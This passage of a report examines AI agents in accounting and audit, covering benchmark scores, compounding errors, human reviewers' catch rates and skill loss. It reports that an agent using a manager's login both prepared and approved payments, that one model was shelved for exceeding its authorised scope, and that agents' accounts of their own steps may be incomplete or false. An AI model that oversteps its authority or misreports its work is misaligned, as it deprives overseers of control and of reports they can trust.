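| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

The best model met more than half the criteria, but the most consistent model got only about four of the 160 tasks right every time. An audit firm would care more about consistency. If an agent gets a reconciliation right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday from the same files, a manager can't rely on either answer without checking it.

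People can do this work well. As a quality check, independent experts solved 20 of the tasks from scratch, and their answers differed from the official ones on 3 of 276 criteria.

However, these tasks were unusually hard because Mercor started with 599 candidates and kept the companies on which three leading models had scored worst. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how an agent would do in an ordinary month. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* lists a top score of 71.5 per cent on a version with 100 tasks. That increase may come partly from better models and partly from the different tasks.

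### Wrong answers from the right files

One practice task involved a law firm that pays some costs on its clients' behalf and recovers them later. The agent had to compare the firm's list of these costs with its main ledger. Muse Spark 1.1 found a balance of zero in both places and concluded that the ledger needed no correction.

The law firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers as an ordinary expense instead of as costs to recover. The agent found the bills but never opened the document that determined how to treat them. A manager who saw only the agent's final schedule would have seen two figures that agreed. The agent met 11 of the 24 criteria.

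Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. Reasoning failures made up 59 to 79 per cent of each model's errors, and none of the 74 came from misusing a tool. For instance, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. A reviewer would have missed this mistake by checking only that the report existed and the amount was right, and not whether a director could give that permission.

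An agent can also answer a question correctly but leave out something the client needs to know. In one example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work in 50 simulated environments, a woman who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence condition for exempting up to $250,000 of gains from tax. But it did not mention that she would stop meeting the condition around the end of August 2027, which she would need to know if the sale fell through.

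Adding more agents did not solve these problems. Benchek and colleagues also ran eight of the models in a system designed with Ramp that let the main agent give parts of a task to other agents. The average score rose by only 1.2 percentage points, and only Grok 4.5 clearly improved. This was just one design, but the result is a reason to doubt that an orchestration agent will make up for poor accounting judgement in the agents it coordinates.

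Some models did much better when they could spend more. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8 per cent of the criteria with a limit of $1 per task and 55.2 per cent with a limit of $50. Muse Spark 1.1 did almost as well at the $50 limit but spent about a sixth as much. A firm that tests an agent with a generous budget and then cuts that budget is therefore using a less reliable agent than the one it tested.

### How small errors add up

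Errors accumulate over the steps of one agent's task as they do along a chain of agents. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it finishes 50 steps without a mistake about 61 per cent of the time (0.99^50).

| Number of steps | Each step 99% reliable | Each step 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

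Cutting the error rate at each step from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent makes little difference to a ten-step task, but it means that a 200-step task that usually failed will usually succeed. A modest improvement in a model can therefore suddenly make longer work possible.

Checking the work at each step also helps. If software catches 80 per cent of an agent's errors and the agent corrects those errors, the error rate per step falls from 1 to 0.2 per cent, and the chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake rises from 61 to about 90 per cent. Bookkeeping has some such checks built in. For example, the two sides of every entry must be equal, so software can reject an entry that doesn't balance.

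But a check may catch every error of one kind and none of another. If half the agent's errors are entries that don't balance and half are balanced entries in the wrong account, a perfect balance check only halves the error rate. The chance of finishing 50 steps without an uncaught error would then be 78 per cent. The law firm's $23,500 error was of the second kind, so no balance check would have caught it.

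### When errors are not independent

In real accounts, many steps may depend on one decision. If an agent decides how to treat a supplier's discounts and applies that decision to 50 invoices, it will probably get all 50 right or all 50 wrong. If the decision has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the agent would finish without error 99 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent if each invoice had a separate 1 per cent chance of error.

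Both cases average half an error per task. Independent errors are spread thinly over many tasks, but with a shared cause, one task in a hundred contains 50 errors, all in the same direction. If each error is small, the shared cause is more dangerous for an auditor, because 50 errors together may be material when one or two would not be.

Running an agent again and comparing the answers catches only random errors, and the results for Claude Fable 5 suggest that many of its failures are not random. It solved 9.5 per cent of tasks on a single attempt and 20.1 per cent at least once in eight attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been about 55 per cent, so it mostly failed on the same tasks each time.

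Checking an answer with a different model does not always help either. On one task about a new tenant, both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the floor area of the new lease as the total for the whole company. A system that accepted any answer these two models agreed on would have accepted this error. On 93 of the 160 tasks, none of the nine models fully solved the task in any attempt, though this partly reflects how Mercor chose the tasks.

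The British audit regulator's advice to have a second model criticise the first one's work is sensible, because the second model will catch some mistakes. But a firm that treats the two models as independent reviewers will overestimate how many errors they catch. To check how independent they are, the firm could give both models tasks with known answers and count how often they make the same mistake.

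### Usual and dependable success

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that an agent can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated that the task length at which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours. For an 80 per cent success rate, the length was only about 3 hours.

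Even an 80 per cent success rate is far too low for audit evidence that nobody checks. If an agent had the same chance of failing in each hour's worth of work, and succeeded half the time on 16-hour tasks, it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 5 hours and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. The measured task length for 80 per cent success is 3 hours rather than 5, so 14 minutes may be an overestimate for this model. This is a rough extrapolation, but it shows how an agent that can sometimes complete two days' work may be dependable only on tasks of a few minutes.

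METR's tasks are mainly in software, so an audit firm shouldn't apply the number of hours directly to its own work. An agent writing code can run it and often see at once that it fails, but a ledger still balances when a cost is in the wrong account. The gap between what an agent can usually do and what it can do dependably probably exists in accounting too, since the accounting results show the same pattern.

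### Tests that give opposite impressions

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with 12 accountants, hired by Mercor, on simplified versions of four of Mercor's accounting tasks. The accountants scored about 37 per cent on average, and most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 per cent on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time.

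Barton calls the accountants junior, but they were all licensed and averaged 5.5 years' experience, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI vs Accountants*. Their low scores are surprising because other experts got almost everything right on 20 tasks from the harder benchmark. Those experts may have had more relevant experience or taken more care. A claim that AI beats accountants depends heavily on which accountants were tested.

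By the calculation used for Garfield's letters, even a perfect score on 20 different tasks would be consistent with an error rate of up to 14 per cent. Claude Opus 5 produced its 20 clean results by repeating only four tasks, so its score is good evidence that it can do those four and weaker evidence that it can do others.

A month later, the research company SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of long assignments in eleven fields. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model scored 12 per cent overall and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In one finance task, the agent had to search about 2,000 files on the $880 million purchase of a snack company. A model that scored zero completed no task successfully, although parts of its work may have been right.

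These results are compatible. Mercor's simplified tasks were well defined and of medium length, while GDPx allows up to eight hours and requires the agent to work out what matters. An audit includes both kinds of work. Matching an invoice to a payment is closer to Mercor's four tasks, and finding out whether a company has hidden a loan among its subsidiaries is closer to the snack company task.

Scores on other tests fall in between. Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score on a financial analysis test in April 2026, at 64.4 per cent, according to *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026). No model scored above 85 per cent on the benchmark in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* by DualEntry, which sells accounting software.

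There is less evidence about auditing itself. APEX-Accounting leaves it out, and *FinBalance* (2026), which tests whether models can turn a set of documents into correct accounts, does not cover audit procedures or judgements about materiality. In *AuditBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested error detection by combining real financial statements with invented transactions and asking models which accounting standard each error broke. Their tests predate the models that audit firms now use.

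Mercor also removed 24 tasks from APEX-Accounting in which the agent should have refused or asked for missing information, partly because those tasks needed a person to reply. An audit firm therefore can't use the scores to judge how well an agent would decide when to refuse or ask for help.

### Choosing work that suits an unreliable agent

In December 2026 ACCA published *The Agentic Shift*, a study based on interviews and roundtables in the UK, the US, Europe and China. The participants included finance leaders, auditors, fraud examiners and software vendors. Umesh (2026) reports in *Reliability and control risks hold back AI agents in finance, ACCA finds* that the participants found agents often do large parts of a task accurately, but that "mostly correct" is still wrong in accounting. Interviews can't establish an error rate, but people who use agents at work have noticed the same inconsistency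 that Mercor measured.

ACCA advises firms to choose work for AI agents that is frequent, quick to check and easy to reverse. Suggesting expense categories for employees' taxi receipts is a good example. A company with thousands of receipts a month will soon learn how often the agent is wrong, a clerk can check a suggestion in seconds, and changing a category later takes almost no effort. Estimating the value of a factory once a year meets none of these criteria, even if the agent's first estimate looks excellent.

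If a firm neglects checking, mistakes accumulate in tasks an agent does often. An error rate of 1 per cent produces one mistake a year in a task the agent does 100 times a year, and 1,000 in a task it does 100,000 times. Giving agents frequent tasks works only if someone checks enough of the results to notice a pattern and has the authority to stop the agent.

ACCA also found that problems typically arise when an agent has no identity of its own in a company's systems or has unclear authority. Suppose a finance manager lets an agent use her login and tells it to pay all overdue invoices. The agent prepares the payments and then approves them, since her login allows both. It has followed its instructions and paid the right amounts, but it has bypassed the rule that one person prepares a payment and another approves it. ACCA recommends applying ordinary controls to agents by giving each one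 its own identity, clear limits and a human owner.

An agent may also exceed clear limits. OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

INTHEBLACK, the magazine of the accountancy body CPA Australia, quotes a proposal to talk about "delegation of authority" instead of a human in the loop. Each agent would have a spending limit and an expiry date, and a named person would approve anything material, irreversible or visible outside the company. This is more useful than a general promise of human oversight because software can enforce a spending limit without a person monitoring the agent.

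### Will progress make human review unnecessary?

Agents are improving so quickly that any rule based on today's error rates may soon be out of date. According to Barton, the best models scored below the accountants' average of 37 per cent as recently as eighteen months before his study. OpenAI's o3 passed that average in spring 2025, GPT-5 reached about 69 per cent, and several models now score at or near 100 per cent. In January 2026 the best agent in *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks, succeeded on 24.0 per cent of first attempts. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* later listed a score of 82.4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Mercor had revised the tasks by then.

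If an agent is reliable at simple, well-defined tasks, that is a good argument for less review. Review can even do harm when the agent is better than the reviewer. Suppose an agent gets 98 of every 100 items right, and a reviewer corrects one of the two errors but changes three right answers to wrong ones. The firm has then paid for a review that reduced the number of right answers to 96. A firm would do better to have reviewers flag doubtful items for investigation than overwrite them.

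The argument is weaker for the rest of an audit. Agents scored near zero in finance on GDPx in November 2026, after Claude Opus 5 had achieved a perfect score on Mercor's simplified tasks. Agents may well master the longer GDPx assignments too, perhaps within a year or two, but a firm can't use expected future scores to justify less checking now.

Rapid progress also makes a firm's evidence about an agent's reliability go out of date sooner, because the firm has to test each new version. The new version will probably be better on average, but reviewers who have learned the old version's weaknesses may check for the wrong errors.

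Finally, an agent can score highly only on tasks where somebody knows the answer. Benchek and colleagues checked that each of their tasks had a single defensible answer, which a fair benchmark requires. Estimates such as the likely cost of a lawsuit have no such answer when the auditor signs the report, so an engagement partner could not accept an agent's estimate just because the agent had a perfect record on reconciliations.

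## How well people catch the errors of AI systems

An agent that gets 3 per cent of invoices wrong does little harm if a reviewer finds nearly all the mistakes. Audit firms rely on reviewers to do this when they promise that a person will check an agent's work, but the largest firms have not published how many mistakes their reviewers find. Researchers have tested finance managers, programmers and students on comparable tasks, but none of these experiments asked auditors to find errors in an agent's audit papers. The results are therefore only an indirect guide to how well a manager would check a schedule of 40,000 matches.

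### Finance managers and planted errors

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers five documents containing planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Finance managers, including chief financial officers and controllers, received budgets, and human resources managers received job descriptions. The researchers told one group that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. They told another group that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee", and a third that it was Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same in every group.

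Managers in the AI tool group had an average F1 score of 0.48. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall, the share of the errors that a reviewer flags, with precision, the share of flags that are real errors. Suppose a budget contains ten errors, and a manager flags eight figures, of which four are wrong and four are fine. Recall is 40 per cent and precision is 50 per cent, so:

F1 = (2 × 0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

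A manager with a score of 0.48 must therefore have missed more than half the errors, been wrong in more than half of their flags, or both. The score does not mean that managers caught 48 per cent of the errors. This is a poor result for experienced people doing a familiar task, though they had only about four minutes per document if they tried to finish all five.

On average, the label made no detectable difference. It did affect the roughly 23 per cent of surveyed managers whose employers already list AI agents on their organisation charts. Their F1 score was 0.44 for work attributed to an AI tool and about 16 per cent lower for work attributed to an AI employee. They also assigned less of the responsibility to themselves and more to the AI. Emma Wiles told HCAMag in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that people who call their spreadsheet Steve might start to think that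 Steve made the mistake.

In *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), the consultancy BCG, whose staff co-wrote the study, gives the effect as 18 per cent fewer errors found and does not mention the subgroup. That is misleading, because most managers showed no such effect. The subgroup probably contained fewer than 200 people, split between three conditions. According to the study's advance registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the researchers balanced the conditions by profession, frequency of review and use of AI, but not by organisation chart. The finding is plausible but needs repeating.

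Wiles and colleagues also asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents again. When this was free, 98 per cent of the comparison group said yes. When the researchers penalised managers who asked for help after catching most of the errors, only 45 per cent said yes. In most firms, people can request a second review without penalty, so several layers of review may mean only that each reviewer passed the work on.

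### Confident programmers and unedited drafts

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

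An auditor could easily do the same. Suppose an agent checks whether a manufacturer recorded its December sales in the right year. A manager adds up the sales schedule, opens five invoices and confirms that the customers exist. But only the delivery notes would show that some of the goods left in January. If confidence is as unreliable in auditing as it was in this study, a manager's statement that they are satisfied with the schedule is weak evidence that the review was good enough.

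In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) use "auditing" to mean testing an AI system for harmful or faulty behaviour, not examining company accounts. They asked 71 students, most with no experience of such testing, to make a shopping chatbot fail. The students spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with AI agents that suggested attacks, identified failures and drafted reports.

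With the agents' help, the average share of attacks that the students judged successful rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent. But they changed little of what the agents wrote in the later stages. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. When the detection agent reported a failure, they recorded the same type of failure 96 per cent of the time. One student said that with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

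These figures do not prove that the students accepted bad work, because nobody independently established which reports were right. The detection agent reported failures in 275 of 310 exchanges, while the students counted 51 attacks as successful. The students may have used their judgement on the main question, rejecting many of the agent's findings, but left the details in the record uncorrected. That would still be a problem in an audit file, where the next reader relies on the details.

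Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people material to think about from help that does part of the thinking for them. An audit agent might list five possible reasons for a fall in profit, or it might draft a paragraph concluding that higher fuel prices caused it. The students' behaviour suggests that auditors would engage more with the list. But the list might still limit their thinking, because some students began to imitate the attacks the agent had suggested.

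### Accountants who use AI software

Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied accountants doing their normal work. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms, working with a company that sells AI-based accounting software (MIT Sloan, *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*). The software can sort transactions into categories, such as travel or office supplies, and attaches a confidence score to its suggestions.

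Accountants who used AI supported 55 per cent more clients a week than those who did not, and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Those who used it extensively spent about three and a half hours less a week on data entry. These figures come from the economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), which quotes the original paper at length. The accountants were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who adopted it may already have been more efficient. The ledgers of accountants who used AI also had 12 per cent more separate accounts, which makes the records more detailed but not necessarily more accurate.

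Choi and Xie also ran a small pilot experiment that assigned AI help at random. Participants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. This is good evidence that a person with AI can do better than a person alone at this task, but it does not show how many of the AI's errors people caught.

More experienced accountants relied on AI somewhat more for categorising transactions and somewhat less for accruals, which require more judgement. They were also more likely to step in when the software reported low confidence. Stanford GSB, the business school where Choi works, reports that junior staff more often accepted the software's answers even when it had flagged them as uncertain. The researchers were more cautious, writing in a passage quoted by CFO Dive that less experienced accountants "may" rely on AI when its confidence is low, or may use its suggestions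 too little.

Experience did not fully protect accountants from the software's errors. Accountants in general still tended to follow the software when it suggested conflicting categories for an uncertain transaction, according to MIT Sloan. A warning helps only if the person who sees it knows what to do next. A senior accountant who sees a low score on a £9,000 payment to a builder might ask whether the builder repaired the roof, which is an expense, or extended the warehouse, which creates an asset. A junior accountant may not know to ask this.

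### The case against relying on review

Two papers argue that these weaknesses will worsen as agents do more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of research on automation. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests AI agents on research tasks. Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent.

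Part of the problem is the speed and volume of agents' output. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log ran to 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If an agent produced even a hundredth as much text for each of a manufacturer's 40,000 expense entries, the log would contain almost 3 million words and take 200 hours to read.

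Reading the log might not reveal why an agent did what it did. The records are scattered across plans, messages and tool outputs, and the agent's own explanation of its steps may be incomplete or false. Passi and Singh therefore consider such explanations a poor substitute for a reliable record of the agent's actions.

Reviewing an agent's output can miss a faulty method when the answer is correct. In the laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those results across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". An audit agent might likewise check one month's rent and assume that the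 other 11 were the same. The total would be right only if the rent didn't change during the year.

Mitchell and colleagues add that overseeing an agent can make people worse at it. Users who must approve one request after another stop reading them carefully, a problem known as approval fatigue. They also do less of the underlying work, so they lose the knowledge they need when the agent fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss in 1983 as an irony of automation.

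Mitchell and colleagues also hypothesize a feedback loop, though they do not measure it. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired reviewers approve smooth, confident summaries, training may produce more of them, and these will be even easier to approve without thinking.

The person overseeing an AI agent may take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing. Passi and Singh call such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An engagement partner who must sign the audit opinion without time to examine the agent's work is in this position.

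The critique is persuasive about agents that take thousands of actions while one person watches a screen. It applies less fully to audit evidence, because an audit team can examine much of an agent's work after it has finished. The scientists discovered the shortcut with the flies when they went back over how the agent had worked, because they were experts who took the time to look and had designed the task themselves. So review of agents can work, but it can take a lot of experts' time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that effective oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works without constant attention.

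### How a better agent can leave as many errors

Passi and Singh say that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter:

errors left = number of outputs × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, 30 of them (3 per cent) wrong, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors. They correct 18 and miss 12. The firm then installs a better version that gets 1.5 per cent wrong. The table shows what happens if reviewers become less careful.

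| Error rate | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60% | 18 | 12 |
| 1.5% | 60% | 9 | 6 |
| 1.5% | 40% | 6 | 9 |
| 1.5% | 20% | 3 | 12 |
| 1.5% | 0% | 0 | 15 |

If reviewers stay as careful as before, the better agent halves the number of errors left in the final work. If they catch only 20 per cent, 12 errors remain, the same number as before.

The firm could easily misread its own records. It would see corrections fall from 18 to 3 and might conclude that the agent had become six times as accurate, when it had become only twice as accurate. Each error caught would also take more review time. If each check takes two minutes, reviewing all 1,000 outputs takes about 33 hours, which is less than two hours per error when the firm catches 18 errors and 11 hours per error when it catches 3.

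If an AI agent improves enough, the final work will be better however complacent its reviewers become. Reviewers who caught 60 per cent of the old agent's errors left 40 per cent in the final work. If the new agent makes fewer than 40 per cent as many errors as the old one, here fewer than 12 in 1,000, the final work will be better even if nobody reviews it. If the reviewers had caught 90 per cent, the new agent would have to make fewer than a tenth as many errors to guarantee an improvement. A firm with excellent reviewers therefore has more to lose from complacency than a firm with poor ones.

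The drop from 60 to 20 per cent is invented, and neither critique measures how quickly reviewers' catch rates fall as an agent improves. Reviewers may also focus their attention on the wrong items. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites earlier research in which workers relied more on AI advice for harder tasks, where the AI was less accurate. If 21 of the original 30 errors were in difficult items, and reviewers caught 20 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the other nine, about 20 errors would remain instead of 12.

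### Ways to make review work better

One reply to the critics is to ask people for fewer, better-chosen decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action of an agent. It recommends human decisions at defined points, based on how risky and reversible an action is, and fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. Mitchell and colleagues also favour batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it all together. An auditor who reviewed an agent's treatment of one supplier's 80 invoices at once might notice that it had treated two similar discounts differently.

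Proof that an AI agent is reliable has to come from something other than an auditor's approvals. If a tired auditor has approved 500 requests in a row, the agent may have been right every time, or the auditor may have stopped reading the requests.

A well-chosen check can be very quick. At the biology laboratory, the lead researcher looked at a graph of the movement of a fly's front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it does not, something went wrong before the analysis began. An auditor who knows that a factory closed for August can likewise glance at a graph of monthly output to see whether it drops that month.

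A quick check will miss small shifts in data. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. An agent that moves video labels between two such languages can attach every label to the wrong frame, while a graph of the data still looks right. In an audit, an agent that moved every delivery date one day later would barely change a graph of monthly sales, but it would put the sales of 31 December into the wrong year.

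Cited sources let a reviewer go straight from a figure to the invoice behind it, which removes much of the searching and makes it practical to check more items. However, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users treated the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The published failures in law and consulting show that a wrong but plausible reference can go uncaught when nobody opens it. Software could record which sources a reviewer opened, but not whether the reviewer read them.

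A firm can measure the catch rate directly by planting test errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. It changes some of an agent's correct results to wrong ones and counts how many the reviewers find. If they find 30 of 50, the best estimate is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With only ten planted errors, the margin would be about 30 points, so a firm should combine the results of many reviewers before drawing conclusions. The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real ones, because reviewers who easily find an invoice for £1 million in a list of taxi fares may still miss a balanced entry in the wrong account.

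Somebody must remove every planted error before the team relies on the file, so planting them in a copy would be safer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve the measure instead of the review. If managers know that the firm ranks them by how many planted errors they find, they may flag everything that looks slightly odd, so the firm should count false alarms too.

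Independent re-performance is the most demanding of these checks. A person repeats a sample of the agent's tasks from the original documents, without seeing its answers so that they cannot influence the result, and then compares the two sets of answers. If each invoice takes three minutes, re-performing 300 of them takes 15 hours, which a firm might reasonably spend before reducing review on hundreds of audits. Re-performing every item would be far too slow.

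Re-performance can also miss errors in an agent's method. If the scientists had only recalculated the flies' average speed and compared it with the agent's figure, the two would have agreed within the accepted range. A reviewer therefore has to compare the methods as well as the results, at least for part of the sample.

These methods are supported more by reasoning and research on older automation than by tests on agents in professional firms. People may also dislike them. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to prevent over-reliance, so an audit firm that wants careful review may have to choose tools its staff find a little annoying.

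### Human auditors' own errors

*Who Is Actually in Control?*, published by DataSnipper, reports that speakers at a London conference in 2026 objected that firms worried about an agent's errors seldom know how many errors their auditors make. Nobody tracks how often a junior ticks off an invoice without fully checking it, or how many problems a manager misses before a deadline. Jon Toon, head of technology at the accounting network HLB International, said that "90% accurate is materially pretty good." DataSnipper sells audit software, so it has an interest in a comparison that favors AI agents.

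The objection is fair. If juniors get 4 per cent of matches wrong and an agent gets 2 per cent wrong, rejecting the agent because it is imperfect would make the audit worse. The experiment with planted errors also supports the objection, because managers reviewed the work of "Alex" about as well, on average, as the same work from an AI tool. Weak review is therefore an old problem that AI has made more visible, and auditors have probably always missed some of their juniors' mistakes.

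But people's poor performance does not make 90 per cent accuracy good enough. An agent with that accuracy would make 4,000 errors on 40,000 matches, and it is more likely than a group of juniors to repeat the same error. A firm should therefore compare the total effect of the errors as well as their number.

Re-performance would supply the missing figures for both the junior and the agent. Whenever the two disagree, an experienced auditor determines who was right. Suppose they disagree on 12 of 300 invoices, and the junior was wrong about seven and the agent about five. The firm then has evidence that the two are roughly equal at this task, though 12 disagreements are too few to establish which is better. Few firms currently have even this much evidence about either their juniors or their agents.

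### Losing skills and never learning them

George Botic of the PCAOB called the loss of human skill an "automation paradox" in 2025. He quoted the writer Margaret Heffernan: "The less we do something, the worse we get at it." According to Accounting Today's *A fireside chat with the PCAOB's George Botic*, he concluded that the more technology auditors use, the greater the risk to their scepticism and judgement. He proposed that the PCAOB study the effects and hold public discussions, but did not want auditors to stop using technology.

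Botic offered an argument but no measurements. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of declining skill and attention among users of automated systems, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Essay writing differs greatly from auditing, and an auditor who stops matching invoices may spend the time on harder work. Choi and Xie found that accountants who used AI spent more time on clients and on checking quality. Whether auditors lose skill probably depends on what work they do instead.

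An experienced auditor who gets out of practice can at least remember what a suspicious invoice looks like, but a junior who has always worked with agents may never have learned. DataSnipper reports that at RSM Cayman, a task that took a junior five or six hours last year now takes six or seven minutes. The junior loses nearly all the practice that task provided, and in a few years may be the manager who reviews the agent's work.

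The experienced accountants in Choi and Xie's study used AI well, but most of them presumably learned their trade before it existed. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how well future accountants will use it. A firm that needs the same judgement in ten years will have to find another way to develop it.

Some conference speakers doubted that juniors learn judgement from checking invoices. They said that audits tend to fail over harder questions, such as whether a company can stay in business for another year, and that checking bank balances doesn't teach anyone to answer those. Much of a junior's traditional work is indeed mindless, but a junior who has seen 2,000 ordinary invoices has some idea of what an unusual one looks like, and collecting them means talking to the client's staff. Early findings in the University of Manchester's *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly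 and effectively* suggest that fieldwork, contact with clients and mentoring are vital to professional judgement.

The speakers proposed training juniors like pilots, with simulated failures from their first day. This could teach some things faster than real work. If 1 per cent of real invoices contain an error, a junior has to check 2,000 to see 20 errors. In a simulator where one invoice in five is wrong, they would have to check only 100. They would also find out immediately which errors they had missed, which rarely happens on an audit.

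It is hard to train people in a simulator to stay alert when almost every result is correct. Trainees who know that a fifth of the invoices are faulty will check every one carefully, while a reviewer of a good agent may see 200 correct results in a row. Training should therefore include long sets with one error or none.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. In an audit firm, juniors could do this by re-performing part of the agent's work before they see its answers. The 15 hours spent on 300 invoices would then train the juniors as well as test the agent. A senior auditor would still have to resolve and explain the disagreements between the juniors and the agent, and a firm under pressure to save time is most likely to cut this step.
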